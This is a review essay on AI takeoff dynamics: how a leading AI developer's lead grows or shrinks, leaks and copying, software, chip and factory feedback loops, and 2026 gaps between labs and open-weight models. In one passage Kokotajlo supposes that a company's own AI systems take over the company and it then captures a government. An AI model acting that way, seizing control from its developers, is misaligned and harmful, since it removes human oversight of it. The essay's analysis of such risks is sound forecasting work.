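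Kokotajlo compared projects that keep all their ideas to themselves to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second still passes every point three seconds after the first. Similarly, the leading project has more ideas and so discovers new ones faster, which widens its lead in ideas, but the follower reaches each stage after the same delay.

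Real projects also use ideas that others publish. Kokotajlo supposed that the leader makes 10 per cent of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90 per cent from public sources. This is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and supplies 90 per cent of the first car's acceleration. The distance between the cars grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks greatly.

Suppose that in the earlier example both sides also gain public ideas. The leader now gains 500 ideas a year, 450 of them public and 50 its own, while the follower gains the same 450 and finds 40 itself. After a year the leader's advantage has grown from 100 to 110 ideas, which the follower, at 490 a year, could match in about 0.22 years. Growing by ten ideas a year, the advantage would take nearly ninety years to become a two-year lead again.

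Kokotajlo wrote that keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be "almost as hard as growing a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead" in the twentieth century. He listed several things that could help the leader, such as lobbying for rules that keep competitors out, attracting the best staff and investors, and collecting more data as more people use its products. He thought these would have to be very strong to offset the shrinking of the lead. He agreed with a reader that a decisive advantage was still possible in a slow takeoff, but said his main argument for it now led to nearly the opposite conclusion, that getting far enough ahead becomes harder for anyone as progress is more widely distributed.

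### How the capability gap changes

Other writers expect a lead to widen without limit. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that once AI automates its own development, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow, making even a small lead insurmountable. The example of the cars supports part of this, since the distance grows if nobody shares anything. But leaks and copying can close even a capability lead, so the claim that it can only grow is too strong. How fast the gap widens without leaks or copying depends on the shape of the growth curve.

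Suppose the follower repeats the leader's path exactly, half a year later. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.41 times as capable as the follower, though the absolute difference keeps growing. With faster exponential growth, the same delay produces a larger ratio, which is also constant. If capability doubles every month, the leader is six doublings ahead, or 64 times as capable.

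The ratio itself rises if the growth rate keeps increasing. A simple curve of this kind is

capability = K / (T − t)

where t is the time in years, K is a constant, and T is the date at which the formula goes to infinity. A follower that is L years behind has a capability of K / (T + L − t). Dividing the leader's capability by the follower's gives

capability ratio = 1 + L / (T − t)

The table uses K = 1 and a lag of half a year. The numbers are an illustration, not a forecast.

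| Time left until T | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio | Ratio if capability doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 years | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 0.05 years | 20 | 1.8 | 11 | 1.41 |

The clock-time lead is six months in every row, but it gives the leader a 25 per cent advantage two years before T and an elevenfold advantage 18 days before T. So even with Kokotajlo's correction, a leader that merely keeps its clock-time lead can still become overwhelmingly stronger if growth accelerates in this way.

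No real system becomes infinitely capable, so the leader must slow down before T. Suppose it stops improving 18 days before T, when it is 11 times as capable as the follower. If the follower continues along the same curve, the ratio falls to 6 after three months and to 1 after six. The leader remains more than twice as capable as the follower until the last 18 days of those six months. Such a temporary lead could be decisive only if the leader used it within the half-year or turned it into something lasting, such as control of chips or territory.

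In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson applies the same curve to national economies. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, one that starts eight times as large stays eight times as large. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the bigger country pulls away and can eventually produce almost all the world's output. In his equation, a smaller economy follows the same path as a larger one, only later, so a difference in size is equivalent to a delay. This simple version leaves out trade and copying, and Davidson considers copying the strongest objection to his argument.

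### Shared progress and the speed of leaks

Exact repetition assumes that neither side learns from the other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares closed laboratories with ones that exchange improvements. In its simulations, closed laboratories gradually diverge as each builds on its own gains. When laboratories share a great deal, an improvement in one makes research in the others more productive, and three developers can together sustain accelerating progress that none could sustain alone. The parameters are illustrative, but the contrast corresponds to Kokotajlo's cars with and without the wind. Rapid progress favours the leader if most of it happens inside the leader's own organisation, but helps followers if it comes from a shared pool.

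Even a secretive project leaks some of its ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists several ways ideas reach laboratories with less computing power, including gossip among researchers, staff who change jobs, and attempts to reconstruct a method from public information. Learning that something is possible may also prompt other laboratories to put much more effort into it. Whether a lead grows or shrinks as progress accelerates depends partly on whether these channels speed up along with research.

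Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, has a formula that makes this precise. The leader advances at a steady speed v. The follower's own research advances at speed a, and each month the follower also absorbs a fraction d of the capability gap. A wide gap leaves more to copy and so helps the follower catch up, while a narrow gap leaves less. The two countries therefore settle at a distance where they move equally fast:

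resting gap = (v − a) / d

Dividing this gap by the leader's speed gives the follower's lag in months, (1 − a/v) / d. Suppose the follower's own research is a fifth as fast as the leader's progress and 10 per cent of the gap leaks every month. The lag then settles at eight months. If research on both sides becomes ten times as fast but leaks do not, the capability gap becomes ten times as wide and the lag is still eight months. If leaks also become ten times as fast, the capability gap stays at its original size and the lag falls to about 24 days.

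The argument in Kokotajlo's original essay depends on leaks staying slow. His review adds that public discoveries reach everyone at once, however fast they arrive, so a leader that relies on them cannot keep followers as far behind as before by guarding its secrets. In Gan's model, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level depends on what the leader does next. In his main scenario the follower is six months behind, but it would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. To fit both numbers, 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress must come from the leader's ideas. Gan took the two durations from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 81 per cent is derived from assumptions rather than measured. In a simpler version of the model with constant speeds, the share ranges from 58 per cent for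 an eight-month lag to 94 per cent for a four-month lag.

Security can lengthen such a lead. In the full model, halving the rate of leaks adds 2.9 months to the 12 months the follower needs, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months. Gan does not include the cost of either measure.

In a 2025 online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo and Davidson debated how fast technology would leak from the leading country to others. Kokotajlo argued that copying happens at a human pace. Even if one country's technology advances a hundred times as fast as before, foreign engineers still need about as long as they do now to take apart a new product, understand it and build their own version, which may be obsolete by then. He added that human spying would almost disappear once AI systems did the research and few people knew the secrets. Davidson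 asked why AI would speed up invention more than imitation, since the imitator has a finished product to study.

They turned out to have different followers in mind. Kokotajlo was thinking of humans trying to copy a superintelligence, while Davidson was thinking of countries that had capable AI themselves. Kokotajlo then agreed that copying might speed up almost a hundredfold if both sides had similarly good AI.

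The length of the interval therefore affects how fast ideas spread. If it is short, a follower six months behind may have to study the leader's work with people or much weaker AI, so copying falls far behind invention. If it is long, the follower's AI is nearly as good as the leader's, and copying can speed up almost as much as research does. A long interval does not guarantee this, since the leader could prevent foreign rivals from using its best systems.

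Davidson estimated that a six-month lead during a fast software intelligence explosion could mean a millionfold difference in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. He considered this roughly equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. He agreed that a country using AI that far behind might copy too slowly to catch up. But he expected followers to get nearly equal AI once the explosion slowed, and if building factories and robots took many more years, they would still have time to use it. Kokotajlo thought the leader's factories would already be too far ahead by then. Whether they would be depends on how quickly software gains become physical ones.

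### Which kind of lead brings power

A reader of Kokotajlo's review asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in clock time. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and said a better model would probably be based on ideas. His premise about the industrial era, that the necessary lead in years shrinks in proportion to the speed of progress, is equivalent to a fixed necessary lead in ideas. For example, a 30-year lead at 50 ideas a year and a three-year lead at 500 ideas a year are both leads of 1,500 ideas.

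If so, a leader with 100 secret ideas loses nothing when progress speeds up and its lead falls from two years to ten weeks, because it is still 1,400 ideas short. Acceleration helps the leader only if it makes its stock of secret ideas grow faster. Kokotajlo mistakenly assumed that a project that started three years ahead would still be three years ahead at ten times the speed. For that to be true, its stock of secret ideas would have to grow tenfold.

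A fixed number of ideas may also be the wrong threshold. Suppose the leader has 1,100 ideas, 100 of them secret, and the follower has 1,000, so the leader is 10 per cent ahead. After 9,000 public discoveries, the totals are 10,100 and 10,000, and the leader is only 1 per cent ahead. Whether this matters depends on what the 100 secret ideas are for. A rival could safely ignore a hundred ideas that improve office software, but not a single idea that disables its missiles.

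Another reader observed that different abilities may advance at different rates. Progress in a new field may be quick until the easy discoveries run out, and competitors with different strengths will focus on different fields. One competitor might have a broad advantage across many areas, or a "tall" one in a single area important enough to decide a conflict. Measuring the lead with a single number would miss a tall advantage, which is the kind Sotala described.

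IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which examines when China would expect American superintelligence to leave it powerless, also treats the capability gap as what matters. Reaching superintelligence a week early does not bring supremacy if the other side's AI is always nearly as good. But the lead in clock time matters too, because it limits how long the leader has to use its advantage before its rival reaches the same level. Using an advantage takes time, so an elevenfold advantage that lasts an afternoon may be less useful than a twofold one that lasts two years.

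### Coalitions, states and companies

A leader well ahead of each rival may still be weaker than all of them together. Kokotajlo considered this objection in his original essay, using the example of a country that kept all its secrets during the Industrial Revolution. The other countries could have united, shared their technology with each other and withheld it from that country. Trade has a similar effect without any agreement, because a country that refuses to sell its technology earns less and has less to invest in new technology.

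He replied that a coalition to share AI research would be harder to organise than a trade embargo. Economic growth depends on millions of people doing different things, but he thought AI progress depended much more on a few exceptional people talking face to face. He later added that a large coalition would be worse at keeping secrets than a single company, so the leader could use its rivals' discoveries while hiding its own.

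The argument about exceptional people has become weaker because frontier research depends heavily on computing power and AI does a growing share of the work. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them. Partners could pool chips, data and models without bringing all their best researchers into one building. They would still have to trust one another with those models, and secrets would still be hard to keep in a large group.

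Kokotajlo also pointed out that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. His claim that one project could win then still holds, but it means something different. An alliance of most of the world's states outcompeting a single company is very different from one company defeating everyone. Kokotajlo partly conceded this when he asked whether it would be fair to call the whole world economy one project. He still thought a coalition was closer to a single power, because only a few people would control its AI.

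According to Forethought's analysis, if all countries have access to AI that makes growth accelerate, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest without trading with them. The United States produces about a quarter, so if it cut itself off, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. Davidson thinks a leader in AI might reach more than half. By his estimate, a gain as large as Britain's in the Industrial Revolution would raise the US share to about 70 per cent, and the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

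Even then, the leader would have to stop its technology from spreading, which would take a large government effort. American companies would compete to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, and foreign firms would learn from the products they helped make. The government would have to block profitable sales to gain a larger share of future output. Davidson thinks this would probably happen only if a small group had seized power, or if an alliance wanted to shut out authoritarian rivals. Kokotajlo thought an AI company could sell entertainment, medicines and software while keeping its best AI and industrial technology.

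*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes Christiano as agreeing with Kokotajlo that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would tend to happen faster if progress accelerated. He did not think the same of smaller entities such as companies. A major state starts with a large share of the world's industry, people and weapons, and can tax or direct the companies on its territory, while a company starts with much less and has to buy most of what it needs from others.

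In the exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo tried to imagine a small power winning. He supposed that Israel was six months ahead with 5 per cent of the world's computing power, while the United States had more than ten times as much. He immediately withdrew the example because the United States would catch up quickly. He kept only a version in which the United States still needed six months to reach superintelligence, which he called unlikely. A six-month lead thus assumes that both competitors progress equally fast from the same point, and a follower with ten times the computing power can shorten it considerably.

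Kokotajlo imagined a different route to power for companies. A company would use its technology to gain control of the American government through lobbying and activism, rather than fight it. He usually imagined that the company's own AI systems would have taken over the company first. Small groups have often gained control of large organisations, and such a group would not need more resources than the state it captured. He also thought that doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a company a decisive advantage. That is a very large share for one company, and he offered no calculation for the threshold.

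Davidson considered whether a company could instead outgrow everyone economically. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about 400 trillion dollars' worth. Suppose the company acquires a trillion dollars' worth of machines and factories that can build copies of themselves. If they double every month, it will have 512 trillion dollars' worth after nine months. If they double once a year, which was his estimate for the period just after AI reaches human level, it will have less than two trillion by then. He later decided that a software intelligence explosion would probably come first and might make much faster doubling possible. Even so, he thought a company was unlikely to succeed, partly because its government would have strong security reasons to step in.

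## Software, chips and factories as drivers of the transition

A six-month lead is a bigger advantage if the leader already owns everything it needs to speed up its progress. An AI company can improve its software on the chips it has, but making more chips takes designers, machine builders, factories and mines in many countries. The number of powers that emerge may therefore depend as much on what drives the acceleration as on how fast it is.

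### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three loops through which AI could help produce better AI. In the software loop, AI takes over the research at AI companies and improves algorithms, training data and the use of finished models. In the chip technology loop, it takes over the research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds machines for chip factories. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

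Each loop has a delay. Training a leading model takes about three months, though improving a finished model can be much quicker. Factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but printing as many chips as the world already has probably takes roughly a year, since Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months. New chip factories take years to build.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone makes progress accelerate | Room to increase effective compute |
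|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months | About 50% | About 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Many months | About 65% | About 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years | About 80% | About 10⁵ times with energy captured on Earth |

The percentages leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war, and the three researchers call these numbers very rough. Progress accelerates if doubling the effort that goes into a loop more than doubles what comes out. In chip production, for example, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in the robots is enough for acceleration, unless raw materials become too hard to extract. The software loop has room for about 12 years of progress at the recent pace, with effective compute growing about tenfold a year.

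Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate the training data themselves. Chip research is harder to automate, since specialists pass on much of their knowledge in person and have to test ideas in the physical world. Chip production comes last because it needs advanced robots. Each stage creates a feedback loop that adds to the earlier ones, so there are three likely kinds of intelligence explosion. A software explosion needs only better software, an "AI-technology" explosion also needs better chips, and a "full-stack" explosion also needs more factories.

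A software explosion concentrates power because it runs on existing chips and algorithms. Whoever has the most chips and the best algorithms can improve their AI faster and further, and most of the chips are in the United States. If the explosion is large enough, one country or even one company could pull far ahead, and the company's leaders might then use its AI to seize power at home. An AI-technology explosion would also give influence to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. A full-stack explosion would spread power furthest and would favour countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

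However, supplying an essential part does not guarantee a lasting share of the power. A Dutch company with a machine no one else can yet make can bargain only until the leader learns to build its own, which a leader with superintelligence may do quickly. Suppliers have the most influence early on, when they may not yet realise how much depends on them.

A follower's chance of catching up depends partly on how far software can advance before further progress needs more chips. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, a software explosion increases effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows down, and further rapid progress has to wait for new chips and factories. A follower six months behind could catch up during that wait. In another scenario, the software explosion increases effective compute a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI greatly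 shortens the delays in making chips, so the follower might get no such pause. The researchers consider a takeoff of minutes to days very unlikely because computing power is limited and new models take months to train.

### How big a software explosion might be

Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled the software loop in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model starts when AI can do all the research at an AI company. They assume that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, each as capable as the human but thinking 30 times as fast, so total research labour rises 900-fold while the company's computing power stays constant. The result depends mainly on three quantities.

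The first quantity is the initial speed-up, which Davidson and Houlden estimate by asking how much faster software progress would be under full automation. Their range is 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. An eightfold speed-up would shorten the doubling time to about 11 days.

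Whether progress then accelerates further depends on the returns to research, r. This is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Better software also means more AI labour for research, so each doubling affects how long the next one takes:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p measures how much adding researchers in parallel helps, and its median is 0.3. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Each doubling takes about 12 per cent less time than the one before if r is 2.5, and about 3 per cent less if r is 1.2. If r is 0.6, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before, so progress slows after the initial speed-up.

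Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of r is 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They started from image-recognition research, where efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They raised this to 4 because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, and because finished models can be improved further. They then lowered it to 1.2, mostly because researchers would have no additional hardware to work with and would already have found the easiest improvements. Progress would accelerate only if r is above 1, and several of these adjustments are much larger than the difference between 1.2 and 1, so it is quite uncertain whether progress would accelerate.

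The third quantity is the distance to the limits of software. Davidson and Houlden guess that training could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times as efficient. They assume that r falls steadily to zero as training approaches that limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings in efficiency, and progress slows from then on.

They ran the model many times with different values and obtained these probabilities:

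| Amount of AI progress at the 2020–2024 pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

At the recent pace, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years, and a leader who is six months ahead has about three times the follower's effective compute. If those three years of progress were spread evenly over one year, the same leader would have about 30 times the follower's effective compute. If ten years of progress happened in one year, the leader would have 100,000 times as much as the follower.

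Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. They do not model how AI would improve software or which abilities it would gain. They assume smooth trends, which rules out a radically better method or a sudden dead end. They also assume that nobody pauses to check whether the AI is safe, which makes the explosion faster, and that the company gets no new chips, which makes it slower. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to about 32 per cent in a version where automation arrives gradually, but that version also starts with a higher r and more room for improvement.

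### Whether experiments need more chips

AI researchers have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. If every useful experiment needs a large share of a company's chips, 900 times as much labour will mostly add to the number of experiments waiting to run. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two sceptics whom Davidson and Houlden cite, doubt that a software explosion could improve algorithms by more than about a factor of ten.

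Forethought's model includes this limit in a mild form. It gives labour and computing power equal weight, so adding labour alone has diminishing returns. Thinking 30 times as fast makes progress about 5.5 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by only about 2.8, because they partly duplicate one another's work. In total, 900 times the labour makes progress about 15 times as fast. But the formula assumes that more labour always helps at least a little. If labour is a poor substitute for computing power, the speed-up has a ceiling, which could be low.

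There is some evidence against a low ceiling. AI researchers told the AI Futures Project that with a tenth of their computing power they would progress about 40 per cent more slowly, which suggests they could adapt. AI might also run smaller experiments and catch errors before they waste a training run. Davidson and Houlden add that the most important experiments are about as large as training a leading model. Companies can run no more of these than before, because leading models have grown along with computing power, yet progress has continued. None of this shows what would happen with 900 times as much labour, which is far outside anyone's experience.

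The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing and learning from experiments, as separate abilities. Faster coding helps less and less once computing power runs short, but better taste gets more out of every experiment. In most of the model's fastest takeoffs, improvements in taste are enough to make each doubling take less time than the last. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adds that companies with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

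Scarce computing power would slow the leader and make a sudden victory by a small company less likely, but it would also make catching up harder for rivals with few chips.

### The time each round takes

If r stays above 1 and software has no limits, Davidson and Houlden's equations predict infinitely good software by a definite date. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that such predictions depend on treating improvement as continuous. In reality, AI has to make an improvement and put it to use before it can build on it, and the time each round takes is called the generation time. If a round takes at least a month, at most 12 fit into a year, and 12 finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one.

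Infinite growth by a fixed date is possible only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. If they last 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also get shorter, but their total length grows without limit. Forethought considers it very unlikely that the length of a round can approach zero. It suggests that progress might instead accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

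The leader's advantage grows without limit on the curve K / (T − t), but a minimum generation time would prevent this. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stops rising once both are improving at the same steady rate, and it shrinks after the leader levels off. The ratio can still become very large if many doublings fit into the lag between them, which is why Forethought expects such an explosion to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

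Companies may be able to avoid part of the delay from training. In Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord*, James Tillman describes AI models whose results keep improving when they use far more computing power on a task than they usually did in training. Early reasoning models seem to have gained little beyond that point. A company could now use vast computing power on one problem, such as finding a more efficient training algorithm, without first training a new model. That would favour the company with the most chips over rivals with equally good models.

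### Slow physical tests

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, puts numbers on the objection that physical experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. In the simulation, intelligence is the ability to choose which hypothesis to test. An agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability b and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction q of the hypotheses are productive, then

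chance that the next test is productive = b + (1 − b)q

Suppose an ordinary agent has b = 0.1 and a superintelligent one has b = 0.9. If half of all hypotheses are productive, the superintelligent agent succeeds only 1.7 times as often, because random choices also work quite well. If only one in a hundred is productive, it succeeds 8.3 times as often. It can never succeed more than nine times as often (0.9/0.1).

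Luuk calls the result a fast-takeoff dilemma. Intelligence speeds up discovery most where nearly all hypotheses are useless, but even there the agent has to wait for its tests. In the simulation, an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time when tests were quick and 902 when each test took 100 times as long. So progress can be many times faster and still take years.

The ninefold ceiling follows from the chosen values of b. The superintelligent agent was up to 82 times as fast when Luuk compared it with one that chose almost at random. The simulation also assumes that a test takes equally long for everyone. A superintelligence might replace some tests with computer models or invent quicker ones. That could shorten many delays, though probably not all.

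Luuk accepts that tests can be much faster in purely digital fields, and most software research is digital. The dilemma is therefore a weak objection to a software explosion but a stronger one to rapid progress in chips, factories and weapons. Superintelligence might arrive months or years before the physical technology it makes possible, which would give rivals that time to prepare.

### Current forecasts of the interval

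The AI Futures Project, which publishes some of the most detailed forecasts of this period, measures it from the arrival of an "automated coder" to superintelligence. It defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It defines superintelligence as AI whose advantage over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice the best humans' advantage over the median professional. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that this period would last less than a year and a 60 per cent chance that it would last less than three. His model alone gave 26 and 43 per cent, but he raised both figures, mainly because the model leaves out automated chip research and factories.

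An automated coder could arrive well before early transformative AI, because it may still be unable to do most other work. The interval from early transformative AI to superintelligence would then be shorter than these forecasts suggest. When the leader reached superintelligence, a rival six months behind would be halfway through a one-year interval, or five-sixths of the way through a three-year one.

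The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts for the start of the transition earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at nearly every cognitive task also moved about a year and a half earlier, so they expected the transition to start sooner but not to be much shorter.

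In its next update, the AI Futures Project accounted for the time needed to train new models, which made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, set a minimum of six months for the step from automated coder to top-expert AI in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for unknown delays. He capped most of the long takeoffs at two, five or ten years because automated chip production would speed them up. These forecasts all assume that AI progresses as fast as technically feasible, so a government that slowed development could make takeoff longer.

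### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A full-stack explosion would begin with power spread across many countries, but power might not stay spread out. Davidson argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that a country with a large enough economy could outgrow all others without attacking anyone. The argument depends on AI and robots doing both mental and physical work, because a country could then use its output to make more AI and robots, which would produce more output. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

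His equation for a country's output after t years is

output = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. Suppose a bloc starts with 60 per cent of world output and neither trades with the rest of the world nor lets it copy anything. The other countries trade freely with one another.

| Bloc's output compared with its start | Other countries' output compared with their start | Bloc's share of world output |
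|---|---|---|
| 1 time | 1 time | 60% |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 67% |
| 10 times | 2.5 times | 86% |
| 100 times | 2.9 times | 98% |

The other countries do not become poorer. They nearly triple their output but still end up with a fiftieth of the world total.

Davidson's comparison with Britain in the Industrial Revolution only weakly supports the idea that the United States could produce more than half of world output, the share it would need. Britain started with a very small share and reached only about a tenth, so this does not show that a country can go from a quarter to more than half. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, but they would have to stay united.

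Trade makes this harder, because no country can produce everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third. The leader would keep its share of world output, and if its economy later doubled within weeks, it would soon make up the loss. It could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

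The loss would probably not be equal, since the other countries could keep trading with one another while the leader had to replace all its suppliers at once. The leader would also have to bear the loss at the start, before its economy was doubling within weeks. A leader whose AI could quickly recreate foreign technology would fare much better, which is one way an earlier software explosion could help a country win the industrial stage.

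Copying could also help other countries keep up. Japan and China grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century partly because they could adopt existing technology. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems easier to build, by showing in a graph that longer computation improved the answers.

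American AI companies might earn the most by using their AI to show German workers, for example, how to build robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would then build more robots in Germany. If several American companies competed to provide the AI, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit, whereas a single American supplier could take most of it by charging monopoly prices. Competition among a country's AI developers can therefore make that country less likely to dominate the world.

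Economies may also have a minimum doubling time, since a factory takes time to build another factory. If so, both sides eventually grow at the same maximum rate, and the leader's relative advantage stops widening. The size of that advantage depends on how far behind the follower is and how fast economies can double. If two otherwise equal economies are two years apart and can double once a year at most, the leader ends up four times as large, with 80 per cent of their combined output. If they can double every month, it ends up about 17 million times as large. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible in the long run, but a follower would have a good chance of catching up if the minimum were closer to a year.

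A leading country could also gain resources in space that nobody yet controls. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would dominate economically. A country with 60 per cent of world output might claim more than 90 per cent of the solar system's resources if arriving first let it keep others out. Without that advantage, expansion into space would only help an already dominant country stay dominant.

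A country that falls behind on Earth could still lead in space. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack discussed why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They considered whether this capacity could make up for China pulling ahead in an industrial explosion on Earth, and whether the United States could use it to keep rivals out of space. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking American spacecraft or attacking the launch sites.

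## How large the leads are in 2026 and how quickly they leak

In November 2026 the strongest AI company's public lead over its closest rival lasted eight days at most, while much of the theory about takeoff assumes a lead of months or years. The gap in computing power between the United States and China is much larger than the gap between the top two companies' public models. Few people outside the laboratories know how far apart their unreleased models are.

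### Leads among the top developers

Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November Epoch reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2.

Dividing a gap in points by the usual pace of progress converts it into time. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. At that pace, a five-point gap equals a little over four months of progress. If the pace has since doubled, it equals about two months.

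Recent records fit the shorter figure better. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 161 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The record then rose by 13 points in less than five months, a pace of about 32 points a year, but two scores are weak evidence of a trend. Epoch's 90 per cent confidence intervals for leading models in 2024 and 2025 were about three to five points wide, so a five-point lead is not much larger than the uncertainty in the scores.

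The conversion also exaggerates how long a rival needs to catch up. OpenAI matched Fable 5.2 within days because it already had a successor to GPT-6 Astra nearly ready. Companies improve their public models in jumps, so whichever released last tends to look further ahead than it is. Anthropic's lead in June was its first on the index for more than a year, and OpenAI regained the record before November. Such frequent changes of leader suggest that the leading companies are close together, at least in their public models.

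### Open-weight and Chinese models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone with enough chips can run it. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the most important releases since 2023. Every 2026 entry up to August is from one of two Chinese companies, Zhipu (the GLM models) and Moonshot (the Kimi models). How far open-weight models lag is therefore a fair guide to how far Chinese developers lag, although it overstates their lag if they keep stronger models to themselves.

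*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models take to reach scores that proprietary models reached earlier. By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December 2026. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind, so American open models do not necessarily lag less than Chinese ones.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, estimates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open models lag proprietary ones by about 4.4 months. It used data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, on how long a software task can be before a model fails half the time. Proprietary models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones could. That length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for proprietary ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch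 up in about 11 months. But if open models depend on copying, their progress will slow as the gap closes, like the follower's in Gan's model.

Mozilla also found the best open model five points behind on Epoch's index in September, and observed that the gap resets with every release cycle. It cites an average gap of eight points, which it equates to about four months. At 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take almost seven months. The assumed pace of progress can therefore change the estimated lag nearly as much as the choice of open model does.

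The lag also depends on the ability measured. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on cybersecurity alone. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best proprietary models had six to seven months earlier, which is about twice Kimi's overall lag. Cybersecurity ability matters for both attack and defence.

Open models have also become more useful in practice. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that DeepSeek's R1 caused a stir in January 2025 but that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They argue that by August 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. They also warn against using the same benchmarks for every year, because each benchmark suits the models of its time. A test that every good model passes shows no gap even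 if there is one.

### The compute gap between countries

China is much further behind in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated how much power the buildings can use by counting cooling units in satellite images, and which chips were inside from Huawei's chip sales. Their result was about 113,000 Huawei chips in operation, equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

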